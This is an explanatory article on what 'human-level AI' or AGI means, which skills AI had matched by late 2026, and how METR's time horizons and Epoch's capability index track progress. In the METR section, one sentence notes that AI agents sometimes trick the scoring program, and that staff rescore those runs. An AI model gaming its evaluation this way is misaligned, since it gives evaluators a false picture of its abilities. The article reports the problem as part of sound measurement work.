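# When AI might match humans at every skill, and the problems that come before then

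## What does human-level AI across all skills mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do with their minds, such as reading, planning or recognising a face. For most of the field's history, each program did only one of these things, such as playing chess. Companies now sell systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that handle thousands of different tasks. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark asked a wide readership whether AI will come to do everything a human can do, and when. The breadth of current systems has given that question practical weight. People loosely use "human-level AI" to mean AI that would match humans across all skills.

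Such a system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers train the model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusting the numbers step by step until the outputs improve. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), the company's co-founder Shane Legg said the result is usually a fairly static object that learns little once training ends, though developers are working to change that. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as comparing prices for a holiday in Mexico and making the bookings, where a chatbot would only write a paragraph about holidays there. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring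 AI systems, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions across the humanities and the sciences.

The most common technical name for human-level AI across all skills is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term has no settled meaning. Legg suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book about machines that could learn, reason and write poetry. A typical AI program at the time did only one task, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Legg meant the term as the name of a field of study, but people online soon began using it for a thing that nobody had defined, and asking when it would arrive.

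In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It reviews the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game and finds that none is generally accepted. Astra had done extremely well on one recent candidate, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, scoring 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the body behind that benchmark, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Legg called the announcements premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Official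 American usage can also mislead, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Four definitions

Two of the most quoted definitions come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants to estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The group told them to leave out any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider feasibility and not adoption, so a machine would count even if nobody bought it.

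Other participants answered a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

By definition, HLMI looks at least as demanding as FAOL, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to carry out every occupation. But researchers answer as if FAOL were more demanding. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that in the survey round published in September 2026, researchers' middle estimate for FAOL was 56 years later than their middle estimate for HLMI. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so wide, and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Respondents may think of a neat, separate piece of work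 when they read "task" and of the hardest job they can imagine when they read "every occupation".

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording covers only what someone could build. HLMI also has two meanings. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than every task. The RAND report gives both definitions, and in one place pairs the older one with the newer survey's result.

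The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, uses a third definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with human performance in 2025, so professionals who become more productive by using AI do not raise the standard. Panelists forecast the year by which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than the year it first exists. A footnote on the same page instead describes AGI as a commercial system that beats *top*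 human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and omits the cost limit.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He set the bar there because a lower one would include machines that fail at things anyone would expect of a person, while a much higher one would exclude many people, whom we do credit with general intelligence. Above minimal AGI he places "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing physical theories and composing symphonies. Beyond that is superintelligence, and he says every definition of it he has found has some serious flaw.

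Before adopting this human standard, Legg tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. His 2008 thesis defined it as success across all the environments that a computer program could describe, with simpler environments counting for more. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about two problems with this measure. Nobody can compute it exactly. The more serious problem is that how simple an environment is depends on which kind of computer is used to describe it, and the theory leaves that choice open, so a different choice gives different weights and different scores. He thought the natural solution was to use human intelligence, in the sort of world humans live in, as the reference.

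Legg also proposes a two-phase test. The machine first attempts perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which researchers know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people spends a month or more looking for something cognitive that people can typically do and the machine cannot. They may look inside the system and use any method they like. If they find nothing, Legg would accept the machine as AGI for practical purposes. He concedes that the test can never prove that no gap exists, since nobody could list everything people can do.

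| | What the machine must do | Physical work | Human yardstick | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Included | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Included | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour |
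| Minimal AGI | Every cognitive task people can typically do | Excluded | Typical person | None |

### Four questions that people run together

*Tasks or whole jobs.* A system might outperform accountants at nine tenths of their weekly tasks, and the firm could still need an accountant to do the rest and catch the system's mistakes. LEAP's threshold allows for this, but FAOL does not. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open both which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

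*Mental or physical work.* HLMI and FAOL include plumbing and surgery. LEAP's definition and Legg's exclude the manual part of both. In December 2025 Legg expected work that is not purely cognitive to stay relatively safe for some time, even if AI's purely cognitive abilities developed quickly. So one person can forecast an early date for minimal AGI and a very late one for FAOL without contradiction.

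*The typical person or the best one.* Müller and Bostrom compared machines with the typical human in a profession. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2025 scheme the RAND report summarises, compare them with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, a test on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. LEAP goes up to the 90th percentile. Some forecasting models use a higher bar still, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive work. A typical person is a lower bar than a typical *professional*. A typical person cannot draft a merger agreement, so a machine could reach minimal AGI without being able to draft one.

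Definitions of human-level AI differ on whether it must be affordable as well as capable. Legg thinks that even after a robot can do a plumber's work, it will take quite a while to compete with a human plumber on price. The robot would not count towards HLMI or FAOL until then, but minimal AGI has no price condition. LEAP's limit of five times the cost of human labour falls in between, so AGI in the panel's sense could be on sale while many employers still found people cheaper.

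### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who agree on a definition of human-level AI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability existence is when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment is when people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working. The onset of societal transformation is when AI starts to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

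The time between the stages is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself, so RAND researchers advise against assuming that the delays seen with earlier technologies will recur.

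HLMI and FAOL belong to the capability stage. LEAP's definition falls just after it, because the system has to be commercially available. The distinction already matters in practice. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. An internal model like that, however capable, cannot count as AGI under LEAP's definition until it is commercially available.

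In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants made dramatically different policy recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to the capability stage, since a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have it. Policy on jobs and education can wait for evidence of economic change.

### An electrician under each definition

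Suppose anyone could buy an AI system that does electrical work better than nearly any electrician, for very little money. From photographs and meter readings, it finds a fault in a house, designs the new circuit, sizes the cables and writes the quote. It does equally well on about 95% of the tasks in accountancy, law and every other desk job. But it has no body, and if someone tells it on Monday that two labels in a fuse box are the wrong way round, it won't remember on Friday, whereas an apprentice would.

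The system is AGI by LEAP's definition. An electrician's work is mainly physical, so the trade is not on the list, and the poor memory falls within the 10% of tasks that the definition lets a system fail. The system is not HLMI, because pulling a cable through a wall is a task it cannot do. It is not FAOL either, because one occupation that machines cannot take over is enough to rule that out. It is also not minimal AGI, because people can typically remember a simple fact for a week, and Legg's testers would probably find that the system cannot.

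A second system might learn, remember and reason as well as an ordinary adult in every respect, but have no professional skill. It would reach minimal AGI, since most people could not design the circuit either, but it would fail the other three.

Suppose the first system acquires a robot body and can rewire a house better than any electrician, but at ten times the price. It would not meet the definition of HLMI or FAOL, because both require machines to be cheaper than human workers. If its price fell below an electrician's wage, cost would no longer be an obstacle for wiring, but machines would also have to become better and cheaper than people in every other manual trade before either definition was met. A customer's preference for a human electrician doesn't affect HLMI, because AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore that kind of advantage. A law requiring a licensed person to sign off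 the wiring doesn't affect it either, because the definition excludes barriers to adoption.

In RAND's terms, capability exists as soon as the robot rewires a house in its developer's workshop. Deployment comes when contractors use it routinely, and transformation begins when the number of working electricians, or their pay, measurably changes. Licensing rules and customers' preferences don't affect when the robot becomes capable, but they could delay deployment and transformation by years.

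## Which human skills has AI matched so far?

Real AI in December 2026 is far less even than the imaginary system in that example, which did every kind of desk work equally well. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved a conjecture that had gone unproven for 167 years. In the same month, nearly every leading model scored zero on the finance tasks in a new test of professional work.

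### Mathematics

AI can now solve nearly all the problems on the hardest mathematics tests. FrontierMath, one of the best known, consists of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the best score at 94% by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of problems.

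Examiners already know the answers to their questions, but AI has also settled a problem that had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes problem, settled in September 2026, is the question of whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed somewhere grows without bound in a finite time. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

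OpenAI's AI agents proved that a singularity can form in a fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents, which ran on an unreleased model and could message one another and run code. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents launched. The flow they found is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows logically.

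People guided much of the work. OpenAI's researchers picked the problem, told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown, and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their flows needed an external force that was not smooth, which the Clay Institute's conditions don't allow. The agents got past that obstacle. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

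The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. It holds that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved many other results by assuming it was true. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of joint work in which Alpöge chose which approaches to explore and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

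No person could read the proof's 17 million lines, so confidence in it depends on how volunteers checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, which matters because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Several separate programs then checked the logic, and two of them have been proved never to accept an invalid proof.

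Lean confirms that a theorem is true but gives little help in understanding why. Claude's description of the proof in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge declined to post it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped with the verification, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what it is. Mathematicians value proofs largely for introducing new concepts, which they call theory building, and nobody can yet tell whether Claude did any. The closest comparison is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one, which an OpenAI model proved in October. Human experts have made sense of that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognised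 many ideas in it that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. He thinks the ingredients of Claude's proof look completely different.

### Theoretical physics

The cleanest comparison with working researchers comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The AI agents got no hints. With access to the web and ordinary computing tools, GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34 and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 27.

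In one problem, the agents had to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions, which an earlier paper had calculated in five. They had to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve the new ones numerically while avoiding errors at the points where terms become infinite. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

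The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right each time. Removing web access barely changed most agents' scores, though many problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature.

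All 50 are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, where known techniques extend a known result. The collection contains no breakthroughs, partly because the researchers advised contributors to publish those instead. Some contributors also used AI to solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked, and each agent had only one run. A larger limitation is that the collection leaves out the work that comes before a calculation, which includes building the theory, asking a good question about it, and turning that question into something calculable. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and the problems they propose tend to dwell on dull details. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have found otherwise.

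Models score lower on a test that grades their reasoning. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five models derive published results and graded each part of the answer separately. The models got between 49% and 68% of the problems entirely right. Even with tools, they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. The two groups used different problems, so the gap may have several causes, but one is probably that a model can reach a correct number through an incomplete argument.

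### Office work and freelance projects

OpenAI built the best-known test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the model's was better, worse or about as good.

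In the first results, from September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons with professionals' work. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that exactly equalled the professional every time would score 100%.

The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, from the company Artificial Analysis, rates newer models on the same kind of task. It ranks them against one another on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, against a reference model fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus would win about 82% of contests with the reference model. No humans take part, so the rating doesn't measure how Opus compares with a human professional.

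GDPval covers work that people do mostly on a computer. Each task is a single request with the necessary material supplied, so nobody has to work out what the client really wants or discover that a crucial figure is in an old email. The experts' verdicts are also less certain than a percentage suggests. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* notes that the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

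Models do much worse when tasks aren't neatly packaged. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on long assignments in eleven lucrative fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance, and the best scored 12%. In one assignment, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts among roughly 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero on finance and on law. On 26 November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues moved GPT-6.2 Astra into first place but called it bad at software engineering.

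The 12% reflects unusually demanding work rather than an ordinary week in an office, because the three chose the fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most, and left out government, property and insurance. Safety filters that block some requests about security and biology also lowered some models' scores below their actual ability. Even so, GDPval and GDPx both include finance and law, and their scores are at opposite ends of the scale. Much of the difference probably comes from who has to gather the information.

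Freelance projects are harder still, because the client pays for a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. Half had taken a person more than about 11 hours. Human judges compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open or videos that stopped too early. The successes were mostly in audio, images and simple data graphics. The 2.5% score predates GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is a baseline for judging later models but a poor guide to what they can do. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client along the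 way, a large part of many freelancers' jobs.

### Reading medical images

The evidence from medicine, unlike the office tests, includes a large randomised trial with real patients. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of this Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

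Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all the cancers found either at screening or before the next round, compared with 73.8% without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

A radiologist looked at every scan in both groups, so the trial gives strong evidence that radiologists do better with this software than without it, but it cannot show whether the software alone would match them. The trial also covered only one kind of image and one question about it. Radiologists read many other kinds of scan, compare them with a patient's history, and explain the results to other doctors.

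### Robots in homes and workplaces

There is less evidence on robots, and much of it comes from the companies that make them. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, teams trained software to do 50 household chores in a simulated home. The winning entry earned 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

Real homes are harder for robots than simulated ones. In April 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had never encountered in training, though they did not always succeed. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and planned to have a human operator steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

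Factories suit robots better. Figure, another American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The work is useful, but it is a single movement at a fixed station, where the parts always arrive in the same position. These results are all from 2025, so robots a year later can do at least this much.

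### Why clear answers fall first

The order in which AI has matched these skills depends largely on how easily the results can be scored. Developers improve a model partly by letting it attempt a problem many times and adjusting it towards the attempts that scored well. They can do this millions of times if a computer does the scoring, as it can with a Lean proof or a numerical answer. A marketing plan needs a human judge, who is slow, costs money, and may disagree with other judges.

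A reliable check also makes mistakes matter less when people use the system. Claude makes errors, as all language models do, but a Lean proof that contains an error won't pass, so it doesn't matter how many attempts failed before one worked. This is also why OpenAI could set 10,000 agents to work on different approaches. An accountant wouldn't benefit from 10,000 versions of a tax return unless somebody could tell which was right.

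A further reason is that a mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it. A problem at work seldom does.

Robots face all of these difficulties and more. Every attempt to pick up a glass takes real time and may break the glass. Simulators speed up practice but reproduce cloth, liquids and friction imperfectly. The internet supplied trillions of words for training language models, but nobody has a comparable archive of the sense of touch in tasks such as folding a shirt.

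The choice of tests exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Chandra and colleagues found that quantum field theory has many hard calculations with checkable answers, and that such problems are harder to construct in some other fields. They also converted formulas into numbers to avoid relying on an AI judge. Other researchers who build tests have the same incentives to choose answers that are easy to check, so published scores over-represent the skills that are easiest to mark, which are also the easiest to train.

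The roboticist Hans Moravec anticipated much of this in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning, in his account, evolved recently and humans do it slowly and badly, so it looks harder than it is.

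Ten years later Moravec illustrated it by imagining human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as a flood slowly rising over the land. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Max Tegmark reproduced the picture in *Life 3.0*.

Parts of Moravec's prediction have held up well. He expected AI to match humans at theorem proving long before housework, and that is the order in which things are happening. But reading a mammogram is perception, which should have been one of the later skills, and software has been good at it for years. Chatbots also hold fluent conversations, though conversation is only part of social interaction, another skill he expected to come late. The availability of training data and checkable answers seems to explain these cases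 better than how long ago each skill evolved. Hospitals have large archives of scans, and a biopsy eventually shows who had cancer.

The picture also gives every skill a fixed height, which doesn't fit recent results. In finance, AI matches humans at most of the work when someone gives it the right documents, but at almost none of it when it must find them among 2,000 files. A skill's height depends on how much of the surrounding job the AI must also do.

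### Can one average sum up the profile?

Averaging scores like these is tempting, and it goes wrong immediately, because the percentages count different things.

| Skill | Test | Best score | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, September 2026 | 94% | Problems with the correct answer |
| Theoretical physics | TheoPhysEval, October 2026 | 98% | Calculations with the correct answer |
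| Office tasks, material supplied | GDPval, April 2026 | 84.9% | Comparisons the human expert did not win |
| Long professional assignments | GDPx, early November 2026 | 12% | Assignments passed, with each field weighted equally |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 2.5% | Projects a client would accept |
| Mammography | Swedish trial, January 2026 | 80.5% | Cancers caught by radiologists using AI |
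| Household chores | BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025 | 26% | Credit earned in simulation |

The seven scores average 57%. Dropping GDPx and the freelance projects raises the average to 77%, and adding three more mathematics tests would raise it again, but neither change would mean that AI had become more capable. The average also mixes several systems from different dates, and one of those systems includes a radiologist.

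A more careful scheme, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids some of these faults by measuring one model at a time and giving each area of cognition equal weight. But GPT-5's total of 57% included full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Another model could reach the same total with middling marks everywhere, and it would be useful for quite different things.

Average scores are most misleading for judging whether AI can take over a whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and a system succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 10% of the time on the other. Its average score is about 90%, but if the steps are independent, it finishes the whole job only about 9% of the time, because the weak step usually fails. HLMI has the same all-or-nothing requirement. For someone with a conjecture to prove or a calculation to check, the system's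 weak spots hardly matter, and its best single score is the most useful one.

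## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

Most benchmarks cannot track AI progress for long because models soon approach the maximum score. The best model now solves 94% of FrontierMath, so scores on it can hardly rise further. To follow progress over several years, researchers mainly use two measures. The time horizon rates a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number.

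### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do without help. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

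METR starts from a collection of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typical tasks include writing a function and training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

METR then times skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, doing the tasks as fast as they can. Usually about four people try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

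The AI agent gets the same instructions and attempts every task six times. Staff look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary. METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

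The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The gap is about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by about a third on average.

Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where each step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The points fall close to a straight line, so the horizon has been growing exponentially. As the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so nothing in the method forces the points into a line.

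A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and what they imply

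The 50% horizon has grown from minutes to most of a day in three years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last model on METR's public chart is Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

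The measured doubling time of the horizon depends on the trend's starting date and the choice of tasks. After enlarging its task collection in January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old collection had given 165 and 109 days for those two periods. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

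Anyone can extend the trend with a short formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon now, d is the doubling time and H(t) is the horizon after time t. By the same formula, the horizon reaches a target H after t = d × log₂(H/H₀).

Mythos's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. A working month, about 167 hours, is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working month in 23 months, in April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will take 40 months, until September 2029. With METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days, the date would be October 2027.

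The starting value matters much less than the doubling time. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours, and starting from there would bring the forecast forward by only about two months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyses METR's data and estimates that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

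The formula assumes that d stays constant, which the data can't guarantee. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic trends for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but an S-shaped curve looks exponential until its growth starts to slow. Forecasters still use such extrapolations in models of when AI will automate coding.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

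The research group Epoch AI built its index, the ECI, from nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be linked through a third model that has scores on benchmarks from both. New benchmarks can therefore replace outdated ones without breaking the series.

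The drawback is that an ECI point has no everyday meaning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. The higher score means Gemini 3 Pro is the stronger model, but nobody can translate the difference of roughly 17 points into hours or jobs.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with AI companies' growing use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. It warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

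To check that the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted unseen data. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four, including the ECI and METR's horizon. Two separate straight lines described the data best, so the pace seems to have increased once and then held steady. But the method looks for a single break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

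The two measures agree rather well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and the earlier rate of 8 points a year means one every seven and a half months. The agreement is partly built in, since the rule comes from models on METR's own chart. The claim that the ECI "nearly doubled in pace" holds only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom, which no outside measure can confirm.

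AI companies keep similar indices. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the investigation behind that estimate, in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the figure.

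### The criticisms and METR's replies

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's chart covers only software. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, and Marcus doubts that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the chart's scope is limited. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

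The chart is also least certain at the top, which gets the most attention. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

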